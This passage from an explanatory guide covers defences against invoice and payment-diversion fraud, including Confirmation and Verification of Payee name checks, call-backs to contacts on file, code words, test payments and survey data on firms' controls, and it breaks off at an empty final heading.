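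Software could read the messages instead. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, and a system with a false alarm rate as high as 15% could classify all 18 correctly. Newer models are probably better at this, though criminals can also write text meant to mislead them. A short, polite request sent from the supplier's real mailbox may contain no flaw for a person or a model to find.

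So a misspelled subject line or a new domain is a good reason to stop a payment, but finding no such clues isn't enough to justify one.

A firm could instead confirm every change of bank details, however genuine it looks, ideally by calling a number already on file, which makes a cloned voice less of a threat. At ten minutes each, 10,000 checks would take about 1,700 hours. British businesses hit by invoice and mandate fraud lost about £23,000 on average in 2025, so the 80 forgeries that the weaker reviewer missed could cost £1.84 million, or about £1,100 per hour of checking. If only one request in a thousand were forged, the figure would still be about £110 an hour.

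## Checking the account name before the money is sent

A bank can check within seconds whether the new account is in the supplier's name, without reading the email. The payer types the supplier's name along with the account number, and the banks compare that name with the one on the account before any money moves. British banks call this Confirmation of Payee, and EU banks call it Verification of Payee.

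In the Tidal Energy case, the bank's witness said that a sending bank could not check names because the receiving bank kept them confidential. A name check largely avoids this problem because the sending bank passes the typed name to the receiving bank, which compares it with the name on the account and usually sends back only the result.

### The steps of a check

In Britain a check works like this:

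1. The payer enters the payee's name, sort code and account number, and chooses "personal" or "business". A few accounts also need a reference, such as a building society roll number.
2. The payer's bank looks up the receiving bank in a shared directory and sends it these details.
3. The receiving bank finds the account and compares the typed name with the one in its records.
4. The receiving bank sends back an answer, which the payer's bank displays.
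5. The payer decides whether to go ahead.

Pay.UK's *Common Confirmation of Payee questions answered* lists four possible answers:

| Answer | What the payer learns | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | The details are right, or a criminal has an account in that name |
| Close match | The real name on the account | A typing error, a nickname, or a deliberately similar name |
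| No match | The name does not fit, but not whose account it is | An unfamiliar trading name, a wrong digit, or fraud |
| Unavailable | Nothing about the name | A timeout, an account that does not exist, or a payee who has opted out |

In the £48,000 case, the clerk enters the supplier's name from the firm's records and the account numbers from the email. The receiving bank has someone else's name on file for that account, so the clerk sees "no match". A better-written email, a cloned voice or a fake video call would not change this result, because the receiving bank never sees or hears any of them.

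The criminal can still influence the clerk, who decides which name to type and whether to pay despite a warning. Most of the ways a name check fails involve one of those two decisions.

### When two names count as the same

The receiving bank can compare the typed name only with what it has on file. ClearBank's *Confirmation of Payee* asks firms that offer accounts through this British bank to supply the legal owner's name and state whether the account is personal or business, and single or joint.

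Software then tidies up both names. Oracle's *Inward VOP Requests*, a guide to banking software, describes removing spaces at either end, ignoring capitalization, replacing special characters and dropping titles such as "Dr". For a joint account, matching any one holder's name is enough.

If the names still differ, the software has to judge how much. Numeral's *Matching algorithm* describes a similarity score from 0 to 100, with an adjustable threshold that separates a close match from no match. One simple way to calculate such a score is to count the fewest single-character changes (*d*) that turn one name into the other and compare that with the length of the longer name (*L*):

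score = 100 × (1 − *d* / *L*)

Real products use more elaborate methods, but even this crude one shows why choosing a threshold is difficult. The last row is for an imaginary company whose name differs by one letter from that of Tidal's supplier.

| Name the payer types | Name on the account | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mick Jager | Mick Jagger | 91 |
| J Smith | John Smith | 70 |
| ABC Ltd | ABC Limited | 64 |
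| Designcraft | Childfreedom | 8 |
| Designcraft Ltd | Designcroft Ltd | 93 |

With a threshold of 80, this score would reject the honest "J Smith" and "ABC Ltd". A threshold of 60 would accept both as close matches, but it would also accept more wrong names, and every close match shows the payer an account holder's name. No threshold helps with Designcroft, because the imitation is closer to the real name than most honest variations are. The clerk would see "Designcroft Ltd" on the screen and have to notice the one-letter difference.

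British banks tell payers that they can enter either a business's registered name or its trading name, provided the trading name is on the account, and that one name is enough for a joint account. *Confirmation of Payee*, a help page from the British bank smile, gives the example of a payer who types "Jones Trust Limited" and gets a close match when the account name also includes the charity's registration number. Wise's *What is Confirmation of Payee* gives the Jagger misspelling as an example of a partial match.

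EU law gives examples of names that "almost match", such as those with missing accents, different spellings of a name from another alphabet, and everyday versions of formal names, but it sets no formula. *A match made in heaven?* (2025), from the Euro Banking Association (an industry body, not the European Banking Authority), explains that each receiving bank chooses its own criteria, so the same typing error might produce a close match at one bank and no match at another. The European name-checking scheme allows 140 characters for a name, but the transfer rules allow only 70, so a long company name can fail the check because software has cut it short.

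### The British scheme

In 2019 the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees British payment systems, ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce name checks, and they did so in 2020. Many other firms didn't follow. The regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) reported a continued rise in fraud received by firms without the check. A criminal can choose to open a mule account at a bank outside the scheme, where a name check would return "unavailable" instead of "no match".

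The regulator therefore named 32 more firms, including Revolut and Metro Bank, that had to join by the end of October 2023, and gave most of the rest, about 250 firms, until the end of October 2024. Around 180 of these met the deadline, and four still had no system a year later, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025). More than 320 firms now offer the check, including over 99% of those that initiate Faster Payments, and they complete over two million checks a day.

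A bank must run the check when a customer adds a payee or changes an existing payee's account number. It does not have to repeat the check for each later payment. This rule covers payment diversion, because that fraud requires a change of account number. But the clerk edits the supplier's record on Monday in the firm's own accounts system, which the bank can't see. The bank can check the name only when someone gives it the new details, perhaps just before the payment on Friday.

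The order requiring firms to offer checks was due to expire on 1 November 2026. In July, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) proposed removing the expiry date, because new firms might otherwise never join and existing ones might leave.

### The European scheme and who pays for mistakes

Dutch banks offered a similar check, the IBAN-Name Check, from 2017, before any EU law required one. (An IBAN is an international bank account number.) SurePay, which runs the check, reports large falls in fraud and misdirected payments, but it also sells the service.

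The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) made name checks compulsory for banks in the euro area from 9 October 2025. EU banks outside the euro area have until 9 July 2027 to offer checks on euro transfers. The check is free and covers ordinary and instant transfers, whether the customer uses an app, a website or a branch. Banks must show the result before the customer approves the payment, but they must let the customer go ahead after a warning.

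The European Payments Council's *Verification Of Payee Scheme Rulebook* (2024) sets common rules for how banks exchange verification requests. The receiving bank has five seconds to answer, according to Mambu's *Verification Of Payee rulebook digest*. An earlier draft allowed only three, according to LUXHUB, a technology company that serves banks.

Businesses often send their bank a file containing hundreds of payments. The bank must offer to check these payments too, splitting the file into separate requests to the receiving banks. A business may opt out of checks on such files and opt back in at any time, but consumers cannot opt out.

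The regulation also says who pays when a check goes wrong:

| What happened | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The payer saw a correct warning and paid anyway | The payer |
| The payer's bank ran no check, or did not show the result | The payer's bank, which must refund the payer without delay |
| The payee's bank wrongly answered "match" | The payee's bank, which must compensate the payer's bank for the refund |
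| A business had opted out of checks on its files | Probably the business, since its bank broke no rule |
| The account really was in the name the payer typed | The payer, unless a separate refund rule applies |

The account number still determines where the money goes. *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), from Spain's central bank, Banco de España, warns customers that their bank is not responsible if they continue after a name mismatch and the money goes to the wrong person.

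Banks may disagree about what counts as a wrong "match", because each sets its own criteria. If a receiving bank's lenient software treated Designcroft as a match for Designcraft, the payer's bank would have a good case for compensation, but the receiving bank could argue that it had followed its own reasonable rules. The European Payments Council has published optional templates that banks can use from May 2026 to ask each other for information and refunds.

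The British order contains no such refund rule. It requires firms to run a name-checking system, and the regulator can investigate those that do not. By late 2025 the regulator had opened investigations into three firms in the last group and two in the earlier one. Britain's refund rules for victims of authorised fraud are separate, and Pay.UK warns that a name check does not guarantee a refund.

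### Australia and the United States

Australia launched its own Confirmation of Payee in July 2025. Australian Payments Plus, which runs the service, reports in *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026) that more than 100 institutions offer it and that Australians used it over 150 million times in the first year. Companies have also started checking whole lists of existing suppliers, which could expose a false account number before the next payment.

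The United States has no national scheme that shows every payer the result of a name check. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve introduced Payee Name Verification, a tool that lets banks check a payee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026). The Fed is extending the tool to FedNow, its instant payment service, according to RedCompass Labs' *6 ways to future-proof for FedNow's latest update*. Payers benefit only if their bank uses it.

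American businesses can also pay a company to confirm who owns an account. Nacha, which writes the rules for ACH transfers, calls some form of account validation a best practice for every organisation that sends payments. *Is Your Organization Ready for Upcoming Nacha Rules?*, from IOFM, a training body for accounts staff, suggests that firms could meet Nacha's newer fraud-detection rules by using such a service or by calling suppliers to confirm their details.

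### What the checks have achieved

Since the British check began, claims for payments sent to the wrong account have fallen by 59%, according to Pay.UK figures that the Payment Systems Regulator cites in its 2026 proposal. A year earlier the fall was 53%. Payers mostly make these claims after sending money to the wrong person by accident, so the fall is good evidence that name checks catch wrong digits but little evidence of whether they stop criminals.

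Pay.UK, which owns the service, also reports that losses from some types of fraud have fallen by 20% to 40%. It doesn't name the types in that summary or explain how it separated the effect of the check from other changes.

Some public bodies in Scotland use the check before paying anyone new. Green and Abbott (2025), in *ScotPayments*, report that about 10% of checks in 2025 found no match, and that 12% of these failed matches were for accounts that did not exist. Payments to those accounts would have bounced back anyway, so the check just saved staff work. About 5% of all checks were suspicious enough to justify a fraud investigation. Green and Abbott do not say how many turned out to be fraud.

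*Verification of Payee*, by Cazenave and Hollette of the French bank Natixis, gives early results from France. In December 2025 and January 2026, 66% of checks produced a match, 13% a close match, 19% no match and 2% no answer. Most of these payments were single transfers by consumers and businesses through bank websites, because few companies were yet checking their payment files. Cazenave and Hollette also found that the number of transfers hardly changed, so the warnings do not seem to have deterred many people from paying.

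*Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, published by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reports 57.4 million requests between October 2025 and February 2026. In a survey, 68% of Latvians had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. These answers don't distinguish fraud from mistyped names, and many respondents may have counted any mismatch they corrected.

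The most informative result comes from Australia, where customers at one institution abandoned more than 570,000 payments after seeing "no match". Over 10,000 of those payments, or about 2%, were headed for accounts on an industry list of suspected criminal accounts. The true share going to criminals is probably higher, because no list is complete, but some of those customers probably corrected the name and paid a minute later. The bank Westpac says its losses to payment redirection scams fell over the year, but it gives no figure. IT Brief Australia puts national losses to such scams at A$167 million in 2025, though the check did not exist for half of that year.

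### Name checks and the fall in British invoice fraud

British losses to invoice and mandate fraud fell by 40% between 2020 and 2025, roughly when name checks spread. Three comparisons help test whether the checks caused the drop.

The fall in cases only partly matches the rollout of the checks. Cases fell by 8% in 2021, the first full year of checks at the biggest banks, by 23% in 2022 and by 7% in 2023. The largest yearly fall, 24%, came in 2024, just after Revolut and the other named firms had to join. But cases fell by only 2% in the year after the scheme became almost universal at the end of 2024. The last firms to join were mostly less important, so perhaps adding them could do little to reduce cases further.

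Checking the account name should do little to stop CEO fraud. When a criminal posing as the chief executive asks for a payment to an unfamiliar company, the employee types whatever name the criminal gives. Losses to CEO fraud rose from £4.8 million in 2020 to £12.7 million in 2021 and stayed above £11 million until 2024, while invoice fraud declined. This is consistent with name checks protecting payers who already knew whom they meant to pay. However, there are so few cases of CEO fraud that several large thefts could produce the same pattern, and its losses halved in 2025 for no obvious reason connected with the check.

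Consumers almost always see the check when they add a payee, but companies often send payment files that bypass it. Invoice fraud fell by 47% on personal accounts between 2020 and 2025, compared with 36% on business accounts. This is consistent with the check reducing fraud, but the gap is modest, and losses on personal accounts rose by 24% in 2025.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the check separately from banks' other defences. The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate its policies on authorised fraud, but the evaluation did not cover name checks. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports the evaluation's estimate that losses over Faster Payments fell by about 21% after banks had to refund victims.

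The check probably explains a substantial part of the fall, since it targets exactly this fraud and all three comparisons suggest that it helps. It doesn't stop all such fraud, as British banks still confirmed 2,305 invoice and mandate cases in 2025, when nearly every bank offered the check. UK Finance's figures do not show how many of those victims saw a warning, a match or nothing.

### Payments that no one checks

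Some of those victims probably saw no warning. The British order exempts any "bulk payment", defined as one that the payer uses to pay more than one account. If the firm pays the £48,000 invoice in a file with thirty others, its bank has no duty to check the name. Banks also don't have to check payments that a company's software sends straight into the payment system without the bank's usual steps, or orders that arrive by post or email. Tidal filled in a form, and even now a bank that processed such a form after the customer had left the branch would not have to check the name.

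Larger companies are therefore the least likely to see a warning, although they make the largest payments. They can still check the new details separately when they change the supplier's record. The Scottish service lets public bodies do this without sending any payments through it. Checking early also gives staff four days to investigate before Friday, whereas a warning during payment comes when the clerk wants to finish the job.

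In the euro area, banks must offer name checks on payment files, but businesses can decline them, and Cazenave and Hollette write that most of their corporate clients are still assessing them. Companies have practical reasons to hesitate. At French rates, a file of a thousand payments would produce around 190 "no match" answers, and someone would have to deal with each one before the file could go out.

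Each scheme also leaves some payments unchecked. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Do I have to implement CoP?* explains that a British bank need not run a check if either account is abroad. Meußer, Huertas and Siebrecht's *Verification of Payee requirements (VoP) under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)* says that the EU duty does not yet reach banks in member states outside the euro, and that some loan and savings accounts also go unchecked. Neither scheme covers a British firm paying a German supplier. PYMNTS reports that operators are starting to connect national systems, but for now a criminal can avoid the check by asking for payment abroad. A clerk should worry if a long-standing British supplier suddenly asks for this, but a foreign supplier could plausibly have a foreign account.

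### Warnings that are mostly false

The regulator's 2026 proposal cites a claim by Form3, a payments technology company, that a payment is 25 times more likely to be fraudulent if the name does not match. The chance that a mismatched payment is fraudulent also depends on how rare fraud is. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, then at most one mismatch in 400 is, so a payer who clicks past the warning is nearly always making a legitimate payment.

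In the earlier example, firms received 10,000 requests to change bank details, 100 of them forged. Suppose the firms now check the account name on every request against the supplier's name in their own records, and 80 of the 100 criminals have an account in a clearly different name. The share of warnings that are useful then depends on how often honest suppliers fail the check.

| Honest requests with no match | False warnings | Correct warnings | Warnings that are right |
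|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198 | 80 | 29% |
| 10%, as in Scotland | 990 | 80 | 7% |
| 19%, as in France | 1,881 | 80 | 4% |

The French and Scottish rates come from payments of all kinds, so they are only a rough guide to changes of bank details. At the French rate, the warnings are no more reliable than the alarms of the weaker human reviewer in the earlier example, and at the Scottish rate they are only slightly more reliable. But all 80 of these warnings would still appear if forgeries became more convincing, whereas that reviewer's catch rate would fall.

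People who see many false warnings learn to ignore them. The Euro Banking Association expects this and calls it a habituation effect. In Australia, customers spent about three times as long on a "no match" screen as on a match screen, which is some reassurance. But that data comes from the service's first year, and people may speed up as they grow used to the service.

Companies can reduce the number of false warnings. The Euro Banking Association suggests that suppliers print their exact account name on invoices, and payers can store it. A firm with the right names on record moves towards the top row of the table, where nearly one warning in three is real, so a clerk has good reason to take each one seriously. The firm should take the stored name from an invoice that predates the request, because a forged invoice can carry the name of the criminal's account.

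### The right name on the wrong account

A criminal can avoid a warning by changing the name the payer types. Chrystel-Anne Pomel, who coordinates anti-fraud work at Natixis, writes with Cazenave and Hollette that fraudsters are already telling companies that the check works better for individuals and asking them to pay the supplier's finance chief instead. The payer types the name from the message, the account is in that name, and the check returns "match". A message might also say that the supplier now collects its money through a parent company or a finance firm.

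Checking the account name is independent of the message only if the payer takes the name from its own records. If a convincing email persuades the payer to use the name it gives, the criminal has supplied both the name and the account number, so a match doesn't show that the account belongs to the real payee. A clerk should treat any request to pay under a different name as a second change and confirm it at least as thoroughly as the new account number.

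A fraudulent email can also explain a mismatch in advance, for example by saying that the bank "has not updated the name yet". Honest suppliers fail the check for similarly ordinary reasons, so the clerk cannot judge the excuse from the screen. Someone who already believes the story may even take the mismatch warning as confirmation, because the email said to expect it.

A criminal can also obtain an account in the supplier's name, or something very close to it, by setting up a company with a similar name or persuading a bank to record the supplier's name as a trading name. In the second case, the check would depend on how carefully that bank examined its customer. If the payee is an individual, such as a builder called John Smith who works alone, the criminal may find a money mule with the same name. The bank would then correctly answer "match", because the account does belong to a John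 Smith.

Many people and companies can share the same name. The check shows that the receiving bank has an account under the typed name, but not that the account holder is the supplier the firm has dealt with for years, or that the supplier wants its money sent there.

The EU regulation lets payers check a company's tax number or similar identifier instead of its name, if their bank offers this and the receiving bank has the number on file. Cazenave and Hollette favour European VAT numbers because they leave less room for interpretation or manipulation than names do. With this check, Designcroft could not pass as Designcraft unless its bank had recorded the wrong number. But the payer must already have the supplier's true number before the request arrives, and the receiving bank must have checked its customer's number when it opened the account.

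The £48,000 firm might decide to phone suppliers only when the name check fails. At the Scottish mismatch rate, the 10,000 requests would lead to 1,070 calls, or about 180 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 1,700 hours for calling everyone. But the firms would miss the 20 criminals whose account names matched. At the average British business loss of £23,000, they would lose £460,000, or about £310 for each hour saved. If forgeries were a tenth as common, the loss would drop to about £31 for each hour saved, close to the cost of the clerk's time.

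## Confirming bank details through a second channel

A criminal who holds an account in the right name will pass a name check, but a phone call to the supplier will usually expose the fraud, because the supplier knows whether it has changed banks. The call is a form of second-channel verification, in which the payer confirms a request by a route that the requester did not supply and does not control. The FBI advises firms to check changes of account information through "secondary channels", and many banks and insurers give similar advice. A clerk who instead rings the number in the email gets no protection, because the requester supplied that number.

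### The call-back, step by step

Finance staff call this check a call-back. In the £48,000 case it would go like this:

1. The clerk leaves the supplier's old bank details in place and holds the change, along with any payment that depends on it.
2. The clerk looks up the contact on file, a phone number that the firm recorded and checked before the request arrived.
3. The clerk calls that number and asks for the person responsible for the supplier's bank details.
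4. The clerk asks that person to state the new sort code and account number, and compares the answer with the email.
5. The clerk logs the time, the number dialled, where that number came from, who answered and what they said.
6. A second person reads the log, checks the number against the supplier's file and releases the change.

On Monday the supplier would have said that it had not changed banks. The fraud would have ended there, and the supplier would have learned that someone was writing in its name.

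In step 4, the clerk is much more likely to notice an altered account number if the supplier reads out its own number than if the clerk asks "Have you changed banks?" or reads the new numbers aloud for the supplier to confirm. Suppose the supplier really has changed banks, and a criminal with access to its mailbox altered the account number before the email reached the firm. The supplier would honestly answer yes to the question, and a busy person might also agree to 14 digits read out quickly. AFP (2026), an American association for corporate treasury staff, reports that 39% of organisations still receive genuine emails that fraudsters have intercepted.

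The person who answers also needs to check the supplier's own records. J.P. Morgan describes a scenario in which an employee calls a supplier's accounts department about a change of bank details, and the department emails its finance chief to confirm. A criminal who controls the finance chief's mailbox approves the change, so the employee gets a false confirmation even though the call reached the real supplier.

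Delaying a change of bank details takes away the criminal's advantage of speed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia says older wire frauds typically took two to three days, whereas those using deepfakes often finish in under 90 minutes. Someone on a live call may have only minutes to think. A firm that never changes bank details on the day of the request gives its staff time to call and confirm the request, however urgent it sounds.

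### Why the call works against a perfect forger

The call-back works only if the payer starts the contact and the criminal does not control the route. When the clerk dials the supplier's number, the phone network connects the call to whoever holds that number, so a criminal with a perfect copy of the supplier's voice still doesn't receive the call. The clerk doesn't have to recognise anyone's voice, so it matters little that people are bad at spotting clones.

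The table applies the two conditions to the checks firms commonly use, assuming a criminal who can write any email, copy any voice, appear as anyone on live video, and perhaps read the supplier's mailbox.

| Check | Does the payer start the contact? | Is the route free of the criminal? | Does it stop this criminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to the email | Yes | No, the criminal receives or can read the reply | No |
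| Calling the number in the message | Yes | No, the criminal chose the number | No |
| Taking an incoming call | No | No, the criminal may be the caller | No |
| Joining a video meeting that the requester set up | No | No, the criminal controls who joins | No |
| Asking a knowledge question | Not always | Often not, and the mailbox may hold the answer | Rarely |
| Asking for a code word | Not always | It doesn't matter while the word is secret | Yes, until the criminal learns the word |
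| Sending a small test payment | Yes | It depends how the supplier confirms receipt | Only with a call to the contact on file |
| Getting a second person's approval | Nobody contacts the supplier | Nobody contacts the supplier | Only if the approver checks that someone made the call |
| Calling the contact on file | Yes | Yes, unless the criminal has diverted the number or altered the file | Usually |

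Calling the number in the message is an easy mistake because it feels like a call-back. Travelers' *Social Engineering Fraud Against Insurance Companies* warns that some criminals change the phone number in an email's signature so that calls reach them. InsuranceNewsNet's *Social engineering and cyber risk* describes emails that tell the reader to "verify" the request by phone and have another fraudster ready to answer.

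One respondent to AFP's survey described a fraud attempt against their own company. Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts staff called the number in that email to confirm them. By luck, the company's system failed to update the details, and the money went to the real client. The fraudster then demanded payment again, and the company sent a wire transfer, but it came back because the fraudster's account could not accept wires. The staff discovered the fraud only when they spoke to the real client.

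An incoming call proves little even if the supplier's name appears on the screen, because attackers can falsify caller ID (*CallShield*, 2026). Leeann Nicolo, who directs incident response at the cyber insurer Coalition, says the biggest change of the year is criminals impersonating bank employees and other third parties by phone (Hurley, 2026). J.P. Morgan adds that a criminal who expects a call-back may call first to make the clerk think the check has already happened. The clerk can hang up and dial the number on file.

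Criminals can fake a video meeting too. CFO Dive (2026) reports a case where a company's finance chief joined a Microsoft Teams call about an urgent acquisition, apparently with the chief executive and an outside lawyer, and authorised a wire transfer. The criminals had cloned both voices from public recordings. The insurer Resilience, which recovered the money through the banks, says a call to the chief executive on a known number could have prevented the fraud. Arranging the meeting yourself helps only if the invitation reaches the real person, because a criminal who has hijacked their mailbox could accept it.

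### Secrets, test payments and second approvers

If the firm and the supplier agreed on a code word in person, it could prove who was speaking even on an incoming call, because neither the voice nor the route of the call would matter. But someone has to say the word to use it, so a criminal could ring the supplier posing as the firm, ask for the word and then use it on the firm. The person asking for the change should therefore always be the one to give the word, and the two companies should replace it after each use. In AFP's survey, 42% of organisations used passcodes known only to both parties.

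Asking a question the supplier should be able to answer, such as the amount of the last invoice, is a much weaker check because the answer is in the supplier's correspondence. TransUnion's *When 'Verified' Isn't Safe* says that verification questions have become easier for fraudsters to answer, partly because so much identity data has been stolen. TransUnion has an interest in this claim because it sells identity checks, but a criminal who can read someone's mailbox can answer questions about what is in it.

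A test payment shows that an account works and that whoever confirms receipt has access to it. If the firm sends £1 to the criminal's account and asks by email whether it arrived, the criminal will say yes. The test is more useful if the clerk sends an odd amount, such as £1.37, calls the contact on file and asks how much arrived. The real supplier can answer only if it can see the account. This can also catch mistakes that a call alone can miss, such as a supplier's employee reading out a wrong digit.

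Dual approval means that two people must agree before a change or payment goes through. Allianz Trade (2026), a credit insurer, recommends it for new payees, changes to suppliers' bank details and large payments, with limits that nobody can override alone. This makes it harder for one dishonest or careless employee to change an account, but it does little against a forged email if both people judge the same email. In the £48,000 case, a manager approved the payment because the invoice was real and the paperwork looked right. Another AFP respondent described a fraudster who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which passed "all approval steps".

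The second person adds more protection by checking different evidence from the first. In step 6, the approver checks the log and compares the dialled number with the one in the supplier's file. They don't judge whether the email looks genuine, so a convincing email can't make up for a missing log entry.

### Attacks on the route

A criminal who cannot avoid the confirmation call may try to intercept it. They might persuade a mobile phone company to move the supplier's number to a new SIM card, or break into the supplier's office phone system and forward its calls. The clerk would then dial the right number and hear a cloned voice give the criminal's account details, so the check would seem sound.

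Diverting a supplier's phone number takes more work than sending an email. The criminal has to do it for each supplier and keep control until the clerk calls, and the real owner may notice that the phone has stopped ringing. A firm can make it harder by keeping two contacts for each supplier, such as a switchboard and a manager's mobile, and calling both before a large payment. A text message is a poor substitute for a call. Among organisations that AFP asked about fraud on company phones, 36% had received a text from a known number on a compromised device.

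A criminal who steals one password may get into both a company's email and its phone system, because many companies now run both through the same online account. A mobile or traditional landline number avoids this problem.

A patient criminal could corrupt the supplier file instead. An email saying that the supplier's accounts office has a new phone number looks harmless because no money is involved. But if the clerk updates the file and gets a request to change the bank details a month later, the call to confirm it will reach the criminal. J.P. Morgan warns firms not to update contact details based on an incoming call. The safest rule is to treat a new phone number like a new bank account and confirm it by calling the old number. Changes that suppliers make to their own records through an online portal need the same check, since a criminal with the supplier's password could change the number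 there.

A confirmation call by the firm's staff also cannot catch fraud that bypasses them. According to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), criminals sent false instructions straight to the bank in 20% of the transfer frauds among its claims. To stop those, the bank would have to call its customer to confirm the instructions.

### The first payment

When a supplier is new, the payer has no contact on file, and the supplier's phone number usually comes from the same emails, website or invoice as the bank details. Calling that number shows only that the two came from the same source. J.P. Morgan warns that criminals also create fake websites and search results, so looking for the number online helps less than it seems to.

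The firm can often find a better way to reach the supplier through earlier dealings. A buyer who visited the supplier's premises may have a phone number from that visit, and another customer the firm already knows may have one too. Someone buying a house can write down the solicitor's bank details and phone number at an in-person meeting, long before the deposit is due. Recording these details for the first time is called enrolment, and every later call-back depends on it. If the firm records a criminal's number at enrolment, the criminal can confirm false details on every later call.

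Even careful enrolment shows only that the firm is paying the company it made the deal with. If that company is itself a fraud, a phone call won't reveal it, because the company's own staff will confirm the account number.

### Comparing a short code

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem, in which two people exchange a long message over a channel that an attacker can read and change. They also have a second channel that carries only short messages, which the attacker can listen to but cannot forge. Vaudenay's *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* shows how a code of a few digits, sent over the second channel, can protect the whole message.

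As a simple check, both sides' software could calculate a fingerprint of the message, which the supplier reads out over the phone. Vaudenay says that this fingerprint would need about 160 bits, or 16 short English words. If it had only six digits, a forger could make small changes to a false message until the digits matched. That would take about a million attempts, which a computer can make almost instantly.

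Vaudenay's method avoids this by adding random numbers that the forger cannot predict. With decimal digits, it works like this:

1. The supplier's device picks a random number *s* between 0 and 999,999. It sends the message together with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing *s*. The firm cannot read *s* yet, and nobody can change *s* or the message without breaking the seal.
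2. The firm's device picks its own random number *f* and sends it back.
3. The supplier's device sends the key that opens the commitment, and the firm's device checks the seal and reads *s*.
4. Each device adds the two numbers and keeps the last six digits, so that code = (*s* + *f*) mod 1,000,000. The supplier reads its code aloud, and the firm compares it with its own.

A forger who replaces the message must also send the firm a new commitment before seeing the firm's number *f*, and can't adjust the result after learning *f*. The two codes will therefore match only by chance, with odds of one in a million for six digits, or 2<sup>−*k*</sup> for a code of *k* bits. Overhearing the code doesn't help the forger, since it protects only that one message. A forger who attacked a hundred separate exchanges would have about one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, and nearly every failure would produce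 a mismatch that someone could notice.

These odds assume that nobody can fake the supplier's voice. *Security without Trusted Third Parties* (Gu, Jarecki and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version with codes of about 20 bits, which also gives odds of roughly one in a million. Its example is a messaging app whose users read the code to each other and trust each other's voices. An attacker who controls both the call and the message can defeat this check by reading out the matching code in a cloned voice.

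Software could imitate a person reading out a code long before current voice cloning. *Wiretapping via Mimicry* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2014) describes one program that rearranged digits the victim had already spoken, and another that could produce any code from less than three minutes of the victim's ordinary speech. In a test with 30 people, listeners could tell a different voice from a familiar one about 80% of the time, but they did worse with these imitations. Short codes are convenient, but they give a listener less speech to judge. In an older experiment that the paper cites, people recognised a speaker 31% of the time from the word "hello" and 66% of the time from a whole sentence.

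People also make mistakes when comparing codes. Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, asked 25 participants to check the security codes in messaging apps. They accepted 26% of the wrong codes they heard over a call and 40% of the wrong numbers they received by text, but under 3% when the two phones were side by side. Those codes were much longer than six digits and some were wrong by a single digit, so a short random code should be easier to check. Having the listener type in the code and letting software compare it is safer still. A clerk can do the same with the account number the supplier reads out.

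A British sort code and account number have only 14 digits between them, so the supplier can read them aloud and the firm needs no shorter code to check them. Such a code is more useful for something too long to read aloud, such as the cryptographic key with which a supplier will sign later messages. In either case, the clerk should call the number on file, so that the check doesn't depend on recognising a voice that could be cloned.

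### How often firms make the call

In a January 2026 survey sponsored by the bank Truist, 465 treasury staff told AFP which controls against email fraud their organisations used and how well those controls worked.

| Control | Organisations using it | Rated "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for verifying changes to invoices, bank and contact details | 96% | 58% |
| Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |
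| Calling an authorised contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Passcodes known only to both parties | 42% | 52% |

Call-backs got the best rating, and no respondent described them as ineffective. But these ratings are opinions, often from people who run the controls themselves, and 59% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. The survey also measured how many organisations have a rule, but did not measure how often staff follow it. A respondent whose accounts staff rang the number in the email might well have answered that the company makes call-backs.

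Smaller firms probably do less to confirm bank details. At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report*, based on the American insurer's claims data, says that companies with revenue of $25 million to $100 million often have no formal process for checking changes to suppliers' details. The frequency of their fraud claims rose by nearly a third in 2025, more than for any other size group. A survey by Trustpair, which sells account checks, found that 13% of American companies had no process for validating suppliers' bank accounts, according to Shapefin. At-Bay and Trustpair both profit when firms worry about fraud.

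Insurers describe many cases in which nobody called to confirm new bank details. In one Travelers example, someone claiming to be from a towing company emailed an insurance company asking it to change bank details, and the accounts department simply made the change. A case study from Uhl Agency, an insurance agency, describes a medical research company that lost money after an employee checked a change of account only by email. AFP's respondent with the hijacked supplier said that someone entered the new bank details before the treasury team could confirm them.

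Losses in these cases often followed a failure to call and confirm the bank details, but the cases cannot show how often calling works, because a firm that stops a fraud has no loss to claim for. At-Bay reports that 82% of its financial fraud claims in 2025 began with an email and that thieves took $285,000 on average, up from $245,000 a year earlier. It does not report how many of the victims had called. *Theft of funds* (Scott-Kerr, 2026) reports that such thefts made up 25% of the cyber claims the insurer CFC resolved in 2025 and are approaching half of new claims in 2026. It recommends calling a number the firm has already verified, but gives no figures for firms that do.

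A firm can test whether its staff call suppliers to confirm new bank details by sending them a fake change request, much as many firms already send fake phishing emails. Without such tests, managers tend to assume that staff made the call. In another J.P. Morgan scenario, a bank flags a suspicious payment and the company tells it to go ahead, not knowing that a junior employee had skipped the call.

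Some insurance policies require staff to confirm changes of bank details by a separate call or email, and a firm that fails to do so may lose its cover, according to Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026). An email to a hijacked mailbox might satisfy this condition without stopping the fraud. Failing to call can also count against the firm in court.

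### What the calls cost

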